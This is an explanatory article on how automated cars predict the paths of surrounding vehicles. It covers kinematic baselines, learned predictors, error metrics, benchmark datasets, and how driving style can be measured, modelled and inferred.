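# Predicting the Paths of Surrounding Vehicles: Driving Style, Sensor Noise and Computing Cost

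## How a self-driving car predicts where other vehicles will go

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the part of an automated car's software that estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds, usually three to eight. The software needs this estimate because other traffic keeps moving while the car pulls out or merges. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 14 m every second. The software updates the estimate as new sensor readings arrive. Engineers call the automated car the ego vehicle, and any other road user whose motion it predicts an agent. Most of the agents discussed here are cars.

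### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at the end of a side street to turn right onto a main road, in a country that drives on the right. Another car is approaching from the left and slowing down. The self-driving car has to wait if the other car continues past the junction, but the road is clear if the other car turns into the side street. Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues (2019) use a similar case in *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications* to explain why prediction is hard. A car that slows at an intersection without changing its heading may be about to turn either way.

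A self-driving car first detects the objects around it, using cameras and usually lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Detection software turns each new set of readings into a list of boxes, each with a position, size, orientation and category such as car or pedestrian. A single box cannot show whether a car is slowing, so tracking software links the boxes from successive moments that belong to the same object. The result is a track, which records the object's position, heading and speed at regular intervals, with gaps wherever something blocked the view.

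The predictor takes in a map and the tracks of nearby agents. The map typically holds lane segments, the links from each segment to the ones before and after it, pedestrian crossings and sometimes the state of the traffic lights, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026). For the approaching car, the map contains two ways onward from its lane. The predictor outputs a small set of candidate paths with a probability for each, perhaps 0.7 for straight on and 0.3 for the turn. The planner treats these paths as constraints when it chooses the ego vehicle's path and speed, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023), which presents a widely used public collection of driving data, calls forecasts the "primary inputs" to motion planning.

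Errors and gaps in the data from earlier stages affect the prediction. Mozaffari and colleagues point out that if the detector gives an ambulance the same label as an ordinary car, the predictor cannot forecast that other drivers will make way for it. The tracks in Argoverse 2 record position, heading, speed and category but not turn signals, so a predictor that uses them has to infer a turn from the motion alone.

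Yao qualifies this picture in two ways. Some recent systems train a single network to go from sensor input to planned path, although the competitive ones generally keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task. The self-driving car's own actions also affect the traffic it is predicting. If it edges forward, the approaching driver may react. A planner that treats every forecast as fixed tends to drive too cautiously, because it doesn't account for the room other drivers would make.

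### The task in formal terms

Let X stand for the past tracks of all the agents, M for the map and other surroundings, and Y for the agents' future positions. The task, which Dai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, formulate in much the same way, is to estimate

$$P(Y \mid X, M),$$

the probability of each possible future given the observed past and the map. The answer is a distribution because one past can lead to several futures, as at the junction.

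A predictor usually outputs K candidate paths, where K is commonly six, with probabilities that add up to one. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) sets up the problem this way. No predictor can list a probability for every possible path, because six seconds at ten positions a second already make 60 points, or 120 coordinates, for a single car.

The full problem is so large because Y covers all the agents together. If each car has six candidate paths, two cars have 36 combined futures and eight cars have about 1.7 million. Mozaffari and colleagues describe the common shortcut of predicting the vehicles one at a time. Each forecast can still use the neighbours' past tracks, but the forecasts are not checked against one another, so two cars' most probable paths may put them in the same spot at the same moment. Joint prediction instead treats the scene as a whole, which takes more computation.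 Yao finds that competitions still favour one-at-a-time prediction, partly because it is easier to score.

### Constant velocity and constant acceleration

The simplest predictors ignore the map and the other agents and extend the present motion. With p₀ as the last observed position, v as the velocity and t as the number of seconds ahead, the constant-velocity model is

$$\hat{p}(t) = p_0 + v\,t,$$

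and the constant-acceleration model adds a term for the acceleration a:

$$\hat{p}(t) = p_0 + v\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2.$$

Neither needs training. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, Gadzhiev and Morochko (2026) estimate v from the last two positions on the track, and v and a together from the last three.

Suppose the approaching car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and braking at 3 m/s². A constant-velocity formula predicts that it will travel 72 m in the next six seconds. A constant-acceleration formula predicts that it will end up only 18 m ahead, because in that formula the car stops after four seconds, at 24 m, and then reverses. A driver who brakes to 5 m/s for the turn and then holds that speed covers about 38 m. Both predictions are wrong because neither formula can represent a driver who stops braking partway through.

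The acceleration term helps in this example, but it increases the error on average over many cases. On 24,984 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, Gadzhiev and Morochko measured an average position error over six seconds of 4.40 m for constant velocity and 10.24 m for constant acceleration. The squared time in the formula explains much of the difference. With positions 0.1 s apart, an error of one centimetre in the last position shifts the estimated acceleration by 1 m/s², and that change alone moves the six-second forecast by 18 m.

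A third formula, constant turn rate and acceleration, lets the heading change at a steady rate, so it can follow a bend. Some learned predictors use it as their last step. In *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (2025), for instance, a network outputs accelerations and turn rates, and the formula converts them into positions.

Dai and colleagues put the useful range of such physics-based methods at about one second. That estimate is fair for junctions but pessimistic for open road, where most cars keep going straight at a steady speed. For that reason, constant velocity remains the standard baseline that a more complicated predictor must beat to be useful.

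### What a learned predictor adds

A learned predictor replaces the fixed formula with a function fitted to recorded driving. Training software withholds the last seconds of each track, has the network predict them, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. The network thus learns patterns that none of the formulas above contain, such as how drivers usually brake for a turn and when they speed up again. Learning these patterns improves predictions even without a map or information about neighbours. Gadzhiev and Morochko gave a small network only the agent's own track, and it brought the average error down to 3.11 m.

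Predictions improve when a network uses the road map and the movements of nearby road users as well as a vehicle's own history. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, compares versions of one basic network trained with different inputs. Each version predicted six paths for a vehicle over eight seconds, and the error was measured on the path closest to the real one. With one second of the vehicle's own history, the average error was 2.63 m. Adding interactions between road users cut it to 1.67 m, adding the road map instead cut it to 1.54 m, and adding both cut it to 1.36 m. Adding traffic-signal states as well reduced the error by only another 0.02 m, perhaps because a queue at a red light already shows up in the tracks of nearby vehicles.

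Adding a map does not always improve predictions. Wilson and colleagues tested simple baselines on an early version of Argoverse 2. When predicting a single path, a recurrent network with the map had an average error of 5.07 m, compared with 3.05 m for the same kind of network without it. They took this as a sign that those baselines used the map poorly. The gain from a map depends on how the network encodes the lanes and relates them to the agent.

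Most path prediction has used two kinds of neural network. A recurrent network, usually a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, reads a track one time step at a time and updates a running summary at each step. A transformer processes all its inputs together. It represents each agent or lane segment as a vector and computes a weight for every pair that sets how strongly one affects the other. This suits traffic, where the elements of a scene have no natural order and distant ones can matter, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of elements. Transformer-style designs now dominate the benchmarks. Some recent ones, including MoCAR, predict a path one segment at a time and update the relevant lanes and neighbours after each segment. Dai and colleagues review a newer line of work that uses large language models.

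### Measuring the error

The basic quantity is the displacement error, the straight-line distance between the predicted and the true position at one moment. The average displacement error (ADE) is its mean over the horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is its value at the end. For a path of T points,

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert.$$

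For a predictor with K candidate paths, minADE and minFDE are the smallest ADE and the smallest FDE among the K paths. In Argoverse 2, a case is a miss if all K paths end more than 2 m from the true end point, and the miss rate is the share of cases that are misses.

A little later at the same junction, the approaching car has slowed to about 6 m/s. The predictor gives two candidate paths, and the driver then turns right. The table below checks the paths at three moments to keep the arithmetic short. Positions are in metres ahead of the car's starting point, then metres to its right.

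| Time | True position | Straight on (probability 0.7) | Error | Right turn (probability 0.3) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | (12, 0) | (13, 0) | 1 m | (11.5, 0) | 0.5 m |
| 4 s | (23, 4) | (26, 0) | 5 m | (22, 4) | 1 m |
| 6 s | (30, 12) | (39, 0) | 15 m | (28.5, 12) | 1.5 m |

The straight path has an ADE of (1 + 5 + 15)/3 = 7 m and an FDE of 15 m. The turning path has an ADE of 1 m and an FDE of 1.5 m. With K = 2, minADE is 1 m, minFDE is 1.5 m and the case is not a miss. With K = 1, only the more probable path counts, so the same forecast has errors of 7 m and 15 m and the case is a miss.

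Published results show the same gap. Xu and colleagues list recent scores on the Argoverse 2 test set, among them those of three strong predictors:

| Predictor | FDE of top-ranked path | minFDE, best of six | ADE of top-ranked path | minADE, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 4.30 m | 1.29 m | 1.69 m | 0.65 m |
| DONUT | 4.06 m | 1.16 m | 1.66 m | 0.63 m |
| DeMo | 3.74 m | 1.17 m | 1.49 m | 0.61 m |

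Final errors are more than three times as large when only the top-ranked path counts as when the closest of the six candidates does. Part of this gap is arithmetic, since adding a candidate can lower the minimum error but never raise it. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE "artificially improves" as a predictor outputs more paths, regardless of the confidence it assigns them. Training also contributes to the gap. The common winner-takes-all rule, which Xu and colleagues also use, corrects the position of only the candidate closest to the true path, so the other five can cover different manoeuvres.

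The rest of the gap reflects real uncertainty. Suppose the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 are exactly right, and that whichever path the driver takes, the matching candidate ends 1.5 m from the true position and the other ends 15 m from it. Over many such approaches, the best-of-two final error averages 1.5 m, while the top-ranked path's error averages 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.55 m. No ranking based on the same information could do better, so a large gap does not prove that the predictor is badly built. However, the best-of-six score is calculated by selecting the closest candidate after the true path is known, and the planner has to choose without that information.

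The two scoring methods can also rank predictors differently. DONUT's final error is slightly lower than DeMo's on the best of six paths (1.16 m against 1.17 m) but clearly higher on the top-ranked path (4.06 m against 3.74 m). The Argoverse 2 leaderboard uses a compromise, the Brier minimum FDE, which *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives as minFDE plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the best path. At the junction, the score is 1.5 + 0.49 = 1.99. The penalty is mild because it adds at most 1 to the score, when p is zero.

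Comparisons with constant velocity need the same care. That model predicts only one path, so its score is the same for every K. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on predicting aircraft trajectories, notes this about its own baseline. In the Waymo experiments, constant velocity had an average error of 11.0 m for vehicles with one attempt, compared with 2.63 m for the simplest network with six.

### The recordings behind the scores

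Argoverse 2 contains 250,000 scenes that Argo AI's cars recorded in 2020 and 2021 in Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and Washington, D.C. Each scene lasts 11 s, with positions given ten times a second. The predictor receives the first 5 s and forecasts the remaining 6 s. One agent in each scene, the focal agent, has a complete track, and most published scores measure predictions of its path.

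The scenes in Argoverse 2 are harder than typical driving. Wilson and colleagues chose them with a scoring program that favoured sharp turns, hard braking, complicated junctions, dense traffic, rarer kinds of road user and agents that cross the ego vehicle's route. They reasoned that much of driving is boring and that a benchmark should concentrate on situations that current systems handle poorly. The average error on an ordinary commute is therefore probably lower than an average of several metres measured on Argoverse 2.

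The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has over 100,000 scenes of 20 s, 574 hours in all, also recorded in six US cities at ten positions a second. Ettinger and colleagues cut them into windows of 9.1 s, with about 1 s of history and 8 s of future, so a predictor has less history to use and must predict further ahead. They likewise favoured agents that turn or change speed. Because they define a miss differently, miss rates on the two datasets are not comparable. Their tolerance grows with the prediction horizon and the agent's speed, and at 8 s it ranges from 1.5 to 3 m sideways and from 3 to 6 m along the direction of travel.

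Both teams cleaned the tracks after recording, which *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) describes as general practice among the large datasets. For Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues removed short-lived tracks and smoothed positions over time, though they warn that errors typical of a real-time tracker remain. The Waymo team went further, running its labelling system after the drive with far more computing power than a car carries. The system refined each box using every frame in which the object appeared, including later ones, so that researchers could study behaviour without the distraction of sensor noise. As a result, the "present" position given to the predictor is based partly on frames recorded after the moment of prediction, which a car on the road would not have.

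The ego vehicle at the junction has rougher data. Its track of the approaching car may be a few seconds long, with a gap where a parked van hid the car and jitter that rain or fog can make worse. The driver may also behave differently from the drivers in the recordings. One driver brakes early and goes straight on, another brakes late and turns, and their tracks can look alike for a second or two. The approaching car is seldom the only agent, and an Argoverse 2 scene contains 73 tracks on average. The forecasts have to be ready within a fraction of a second, because a car at 12 m/s moves more than a metre every tenth of a second. They still include both the straight path and the turn, and the planner has to choose whether to pull out or wait before the driver has shown which path the car will take.

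## How driving style changes a vehicle's path, and how a predictor can infer it

Driving style is a driver's lasting tendency in choosing speed, following distance, acceleration and gaps in traffic. Researchers usually sort drivers into two or three groups, such as aggressive, moderate and defensive. Style matters for prediction because two drivers on the same road, at the same speed, can do different things next. Zheng, Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Modeling Driving Styles in Trajectory Forecasting*, give the example of a traffic light that turns yellow as a car approaches. One driver speeds up to get through and another brakes, so their paths end on opposite sides of the stop line.

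### Measures of driving style

The most common measure of driving style is time headway, the gap to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed. A gap of 30 m at 25 m/s is a headway of 1.2 s. Speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) show how hard and how abruptly someone drives. Another measure, for merging and crossing, is gap acceptance. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* describes models in which a driver compares each gap with a personal minimum and goes when one is large enough. Frequent or sharp lane changes are also a sign of driving style. *A Review of Intelligent Driving Style Analysis Systems* defines an aggressive style by abrupt changes of speed, quick sideways movements, and harsh acceleration and braking, and gives tailgating and improper lane changes as examples.

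Huang, Zhang and Peng measured most of these quantities in ordinary Michigan traffic (*Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, 2018). Their car-following data came from 98 cars with forward cameras and covered 161,009 episodes, each longer than 50 s.

| Measure | Highways | Local roads |
|---|---|---|
| Average headway, mean of all drivers | 1.42 s | 2.07 s |
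| Average headway, middle half of drivers | 1.21 to 1.60 s | 1.77 to 2.33 s |
| Very short headway (a driver's lowest 2.5%) | 0.44 s | 0.80 s |
| Strong acceleration (a driver's top 2.5%) | 0.72 m/s² | 1.19 m/s² |
| Strong braking (a driver's top 2.5%) | 2.81 m/s² | 2.64 m/s² |
| Peak turning rate in a lane change | 0.6°/s | 1.4°/s |

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), headways of 1.21 s and 1.60 s correspond to gaps of 36 m and 48 m, so ordinary drivers differ by 12 m. Road type makes a larger difference, as average headway is 0.65 s longer on local roads than on highways, while the middle half of highway drivers spans only 0.39 s. A predictor that compares every driver with one average will therefore mistake the effect of the road for driving style. The same problem arises with speed. Huang and colleagues found that free-flowing traffic on Michigan highways moved well above the posted limit, especially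 where the limit was low, but traffic on local roads stayed close to it.

Measures of driving style tend to be correlated. In *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, participants who followed closely had to speed up and slow down harder to match the car ahead than those who left a longer gap. The study uses "intense" rather than "aggressive" because psychologists use "aggressive" for anger and hostility, which position data cannot show. *A study on the car-following model for mountainous curves* likewise found the highest median speed and the widest spread of accelerations among the drivers it classed as aggressive.

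Average differences between driving styles can be small. In *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), aggressive drivers kept a mean time gap of 1.73 s and conservative drivers 2.28 s, but their mean absolute accelerations were close, at 0.35 and 0.31 m/s². The time gap would be far more useful than acceleration for telling the two groups apart.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

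A driver model converts these habits into motion. The best-known one for following another car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives the follower's acceleration as

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

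Here v is the follower's speed, s is the bumper-to-bumper gap, and Δv is how fast the follower is closing on the car ahead. Five quantities describe the driver: the desired speed v₀, the desired headway T, the minimum gap s₀ in stopped traffic, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b. The exponent δ, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how the acceleration decreases as the car nears its desired speed. The last term in the bracket compares the desired gap s* with the actual gap and produces braking when the car is too close.

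Suppose a car has just changed lanes, leaving a 30 m gap to the car behind. Both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), so Δv is zero and b has no effect yet. The minimum gap is 2 m. The table shows how two different drivers of the car behind would respond.

| | Defensive driver | Aggressive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Desired headway T | 1.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Maximum acceleration a | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Desired speed v₀ | 28 m/s | 36 m/s |
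| Desired gap s* | 2 + 25 × 1.8 = 47 m | 2 + 25 × 0.8 = 22 m |
| (v/v₀)⁴ | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| (s*/s)² | 2.45 | 0.54 |
| Acceleration | 1 × (1 − 0.64 − 2.45) = −2.09 m/s² | 2 × (1 − 0.23 − 0.54) = +0.46 m/s² |

The defensive driver brakes and the aggressive driver speeds up. If each holds their acceleration constant for 3 s, the defensive driver covers 65.6 m and the aggressive driver 77.1 m, a difference of about 11.5 m. A constant-velocity forecast gives 75 m for both.

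Holding the acceleration constant for 3 s exaggerates the effect, because the model continuously recalculates it and the defensive driver brakes less as the gap opens. If the leading car stays at 25 m/s and both drivers have a comfortable braking rate of 1.5 m/s², their positions differ by about 5 m after 3 s, which is still more than a car's length.

The IDM covers one lane and one leader, so it cannot forecast a lane change or a turn. Its fixed headway is also an approximation. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) found that the distribution of headways changes shape with speed, and that its tail of very cautious gaps grows above a certain speed. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* that short drives behind a steady leader are not enough to estimate all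 of the IDM's parameters. They also cite an experiment in which four car-following models, each tuned to the individual driver, all underestimated how hard drivers braked in an emergency.

### Matching a new driver to a known type

A car that has just come into view provides too little data to fit the five IDM parameters. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Style Recognition at First Impression for Online Trajectory Prediction*, therefore sort recorded drivers into types beforehand and fit one set of parameters to each type. On the road, the software only has to choose among these sets.

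Their data came from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a set of recorded vehicle paths on two American highways, I-80 and US-101. They took 833 pairs of cars from a quarter of an hour of afternoon traffic on I-80. In each pair, one car followed the other for at least 15 s without a lane change. They used 666 pairs to find the types and kept 167 for the test. They calculated 13 figures on speed, acceleration and gap for each follower in the larger set, then compressed these into two combined measures that retained about 94% of the variation. Finally, they used K-means, a clustering algorithm, to group drivers with similar measures.

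| Group | Share of drivers | Desired speed | Headway T | Minimum gap | Maximum acceleration | Comfortable braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively aggressive | 61.4% | 35.0 m/s | 1.0 s | 0.1 m | 0.4 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Neutral | 31.4% | 34.7 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.9 m | 0.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Timid | 7.2% | 18.5 m/s | 1.9 s | 4.5 m | 0.4 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² |

For a newly observed car, the software calculates the acceleration that each parameter set would produce at every recorded instant and compares it with the real one. If the differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood of type k is

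$$L_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left(a_{\text{real}}(t_i) - a_{\text{IDM},k}(t_i)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

and the software picks the type with the highest value. With the same σ for every type, that is simply the type with the smallest sum of squared differences.

Over five seconds, the root-mean-square position error (which gives extra weight to large errors) was 2.28 m with standard IDM parameters from earlier research, 1.88 m with one set fitted to all the I-80 drivers, and as low as 1.42 m with the matched type. Matching the type therefore reduced the error by up to 37.7% compared with the standard parameters and 24.4% compared with the single fitted set. The 24.4% reduction is the better estimate of what style recognition adds, because the standard parameters assume a headway of 2.0 s, twice the value that fitted this rush-hour traffic. Both baselines use the IDM, so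 the test doesn't show whether the method would beat a constant-velocity model or a neural network.

Xu, Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which calculates the 13 figures for the new car and finds the nearest group. It needed at least 2 s of data to beat the single fitted set, and its best gain was 2.7%. The likelihood method beat the alternatives with only 0.1 s of data. That is too little to reveal much about a lasting habit, so much of the gain may come from choosing the parameters that best fit the driver's present acceleration. The likelihood method also needs an accurate acceleration, and the recordings had been reconstructed and cleaned. Accelerations estimated from raw positions are much less reliable, as the previous section showed.

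### Keeping several types in play

Picking the single best type discards the doubt about it. Bayesian updating keeps a probability for each type and revises it with every observation:

$$P(k \mid \text{data}) \propto P(k)\,P(\text{data} \mid k).$$

Suppose the predictor starts by giving each of the two drivers from the worked case a probability of 0.5. The car behind the 30 m gap then brakes at 0.3 m/s². The acceleration predicted with the defensive parameters is off by 1.79 m/s², and the one predicted with the aggressive parameters is off by 0.76 m/s². If σ is 1 m/s², this observation is 3.7 times as likely for the aggressive driver as for the defensive one, so the aggressive driver's probability rises to 0.79. The predictor can then weight the faster path by 0.79 and the slower one by 0.21.

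The result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.15 m/s², the value Xu, Wu and colleagues chose for their experiment, the same observation makes the aggressive type practically certain, although it fits neither driver well. Treating ten readings a second as independent also produces overconfidence, because a driver's acceleration barely changes in a tenth of a second and the readings largely repeat one another. If its assumptions about noise are wrong, Bayesian updating can give one type a probability near one without enough evidence, and a planner that receives this probability will not allow for the other path.

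### Selfish and cooperative drivers

The IDM describes how someone follows a car, but many difficult moments involve negotiation, such as whether a driver will let another one in. Psychologists measure a person's willingness to give something up for someone else with social value orientation (SVO), an angle φ that weights one's own reward against the other person's. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, brought it into path prediction. For two drivers, the first one's total reward is

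$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\,r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\,r_2,$$

where r₁ is the driver's own reward, for example for progress, comfort and a safe distance, and r₂ is the other driver's. An egoistic driver has an angle near 0°, a prosocial one near 45° and an altruistic one near 90°. A competitive driver, at about −45°, gains from the other's loss.

The method assumes that each driver chooses the actions that maximize this total, given what the others do. It learns the rewards from recorded driving and then calculates a path for each candidate angle. At a left turn across traffic, for example, an oncoming driver with an angle of 45° slows down to let the turning car through, while one at 0° keeps going. The method then picks the angle whose path best matches the observed motion.

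Schwarting and colleagues tested this on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings. Their baseline treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with that baseline, mean squared position error was 5% lower when the model let drivers respond to one another but assumed they were all egoistic, 18% lower with the best constant angle for each merge, and 25% lower with an angle that changed during the merge. A 25% reduction in squared error means that the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by about 13%.

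The best results came from letting the angle, supposedly a personal trait, change within seconds. In one merge, the driver in the target lane appeared egoistic after 2 s, dropped back and appeared prosocial at 5 s, then appeared egoistic again after the other car had moved in. Across the recordings, merging drivers were significantly more competitive than the rest. Everyone who uses a highway merges at some point, so the angle partly measures the driver's role at the time. In a simulated merge where Schwarting and colleagues knew the true angle, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars strongly affected each other. It was ambiguous before then, when predicting whether the other driver will yield would be most useful to an automated car.

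*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) applies the same idea with a diffusion model, which generates paths by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The method estimates the angle by Bayesian updating and gives the model both this estimate and the ego vehicle's planned path. With 3 s of history and a 5 s horizon, its minFDE was 0.71 m on NGSIM and 0.62 m on highD, a collection of drone recordings from German highways. The strongest of six older baselines scored 0.88 m and 0.76 m.

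Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of estimating the angle with an ablation, a test that removes or fixes one component. When they gave every driver a fixed angle of 45°, minFDE was 0.78 m on NGSIM and 0.76 m on highD. Estimating each driver's angle reduced this end-point error by 7 cm on NGSIM and 14 cm on highD. Without any social input or ego plan, the error on NGSIM was 0.98 m. Most of the improvement on NGSIM therefore came from using the ego plan and assuming that drivers are moderately cooperative, neither of which requires knowing anything about the individual driver.

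The estimated angle again changed too much to be a personal trait. In one merge on I-80, the angle for the driver who made room began near 0°, rose to about 135° and fell to about 22° after the merge, within several seconds. An angle of 135° means that the driver prefers to lower his or her own reward, which is hard to interpret as a personality trait. The angle is better understood as a running summary of whether the driver is currently giving way. This is useful for forecasting, but it may become outdated as soon as the situation changes.

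### Style as an input to a neural network

Other researchers teach a network to recognise style directly. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Attention Networks for Driving Style-Aware Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, call their system DSG-TP. It was built for Argoverse 1, a predecessor of the Argoverse 2 dataset, with 2 s of history and 3 s of future. Large traffic datasets of this kind lack driving-style labels, so the labels have to come from the tracks themselves. The system works in four steps:

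1. A filter estimates each car's speed, acceleration and jerk from its positions.
2. A clustering method assigns each track a probability of being conservative, moderate or aggressive, based on mean speed, mean acceleration, mean braking and the variation in sideways jerk.
3. A recurrent network condenses each car's recent motion into a summary of its driving behaviour, which adjusts how the main network interprets nearby cars and lanes.
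4. A separate style decoder outputs style probabilities for six possible futures, and a final decoder turns each into a candidate path. Training rewards the system when the best path matches the true positions and its style probabilities match those from the clustering.

Ding and colleagues found that including their style-recognition module lowered minADE by 11.2%, minFDE by 18.7% and the miss rate by 9.7%. They also gave rare styles more weight in training, and removing that weighting made minFDE 4.7% higher and the miss rate 12.3% higher. However, the module also adds a recurrent network and uses acceleration and jerk as inputs, so the ablation does not show that the style labels caused the whole gain.

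The same paper reports larger improvements in lane changes, where DSG-TP reduced the average error by 20.1% and the final error by 36.0%. These figures call for more caution because Ding and colleagues drew the scenes from the fifth of the validation data that was hardest for the baseline. Selecting scenes this way favours any other model, even one of equal quality.

Zheng and colleagues added a driving-style label to an existing transformer, MTR, and tested it on nuScenes, another public driving dataset. Adding the label at the input lowered minFDE from 4.50 m to 4.05 m and the miss rate from 67% to 55%, but minADE only from 1.67 m to 1.61 m. Adding it at the output gave a better minADE, 1.56 m, but a slightly worse minFDE. The gain is encouraging because MTR is already a strong predictor, but it comes from one moderately sized dataset.

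*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (November 2026) describes simulated drivers for testing automated cars. In its ablation, adding a style module reduced the mismatch between the simulated and real distributions of five interaction measures by between 7% and 86%. That result supports using style to make simulated traffic varied. It has little bearing on forecasting a particular driver, since a simulation can have the right mix of styles without matching each style to the right car.

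The main argument against explicit style labels is that they contain nothing new. If a label z is calculated from the observed track X, then

$$P(Y \mid X, M, z) = P(Y \mid X, M),$$

because anyone who has X can work out z. A sufficiently capable network with enough data could learn the same distinctions on its own, just as it learns how drivers brake for a turn. A label can still help in training by directing a smaller network to a useful pattern, and the ablations are consistent with that. If that is the reason for the gains, they should shrink as models and datasets grow. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues tested how their gains change with scale. Style would add real information if it came from outside the predictor's window, for example from following the same car for a minute when the network reads only the last few seconds.

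### How stable and how visible style is

Drivers have lasting habits. Chen and colleagues had 63 people complete up to four simulator drives of about eight minutes each, and differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the main outcomes. This is good evidence that individual drivers behave consistently over about an hour, although the participants were all aged 18 to 45 and wore virtual-reality headsets, in which people tend to underestimate distances.

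The same experiment shows that a change in traffic can look like a change in driving style. As automated trucks rose from 20% to 80% of the generated traffic, the share of following time at gaps below 1.5 s fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars and spent more time behind trucks, not because they had become more careful. It is uncertain whether drivers generally keep longer gaps behind trucks, as Chen and colleagues cite earlier road studies in which drivers followed trucks more closely than cars. A predictor with data on a driver only behind a truck could easily misjudge how the same driver will follow a car.

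Some drivers are less consistent than others. In the simulator study *Driving Style Recognition Based on Electroencephalography Data From a Simulated Driving Experiment*, 13 participants kept one style throughout, eight moved between moderate and either aggressive or conservative, and two switched between aggressive and conservative. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) found that most mild drivers behaved consistently, while a few normal and dynamic drivers varied much more. A forecast based on a "mild" label would therefore be more reliable than one based on a "dynamic" label. Rain, fog and snow also change how people drive.

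Driving style is even harder to infer from a few seconds of data, because an average over eight minutes can be stable when a five-second extract is not. On a straight road with no one in the way, a driver may show no style to observe. Zheng and colleagues note that drivers without a stressor often face no decision. Style tends to become visible when a driver has to react, but the predictor needs to forecast the path before then.

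The labels depend on where researchers set the boundaries between styles. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) classes any driver with a headway under 2.0 s as aggressive. That rule would class about 97% of drivers as aggressive on highways and about 47% on local roads, based on the distributions that Huang and colleagues fitted to their Michigan data. Likewise, the largest of the I-80 clusters is labelled "relatively aggressive", though it differs from "neutral" mainly in its minimum gap.

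Zheng and colleagues applied an existing scoring method, based on how human observers had judged simulated driving, to several well-known datasets. The method has six labels, "aggressive", "reckless", "threatening", "careful", "cautious" and "timid", but only "reckless", "threatening" and "careful" appeared in the datasets. On nuScenes, the MTR predictor's overall minimum final displacement error (minFDE) was 4.50 m, compared with 4.54 m for "reckless" drivers and 1.63 m for "threatening" ones, so nearly all the scored cases must have been "reckless". The method labelled a car with no neighbours "threatening" by default. In a separate comparison, it scored people's driving in simulated accidents and labelled those who had described themselves as patient in a questionnaire as "threatening", "timid" or "reckless".

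A crude driving-style label is acceptable if it reduces prediction error. But it is dangerous for a planner to rely on the label's everyday meaning, for instance by expecting a driver labelled "timid" to give way.

### Driving in other places

Norms for speed, headway and yielding differ between places, and a predictor learns the norms of the place where its data was collected. In the I-80 experiment, replacing IDM parameters from the literature with a single set for all drivers, fitted to local traffic, cut the error from 2.28 m to 1.88 m. This reduction was almost as large as the further one from matching parameters to driver types. Part of it probably reflects rush-hour congestion rather than local culture, but either way the parameters from the literature did not transfer well to I-80.

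This line of work lacks tests of whether a model trained in one city or country works in another. Zhou and colleagues reported scores for American and German highways, but did not report a result for a model trained on one and tested on the other. Ding and colleagues call generalisation across driving cultures, road designs and traffic rules an important challenge for future research. The mix of driving styles can differ even within a single dataset. Zheng and colleagues found that it differed greatly between the training and validation parts of nuScenes.

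Moving a system to a new city could affect style recognition more than ordinary prediction. If drivers there normally keep a headway of 1.0 s, a system with thresholds set in a city where 2.0 s is normal will class most of them as aggressive. It will then predict that they won't yield, although they may be polite by local standards. Comparing each driver with the surrounding traffic would reduce this error, but the system would need to observe enough local traffic to establish what is normal.

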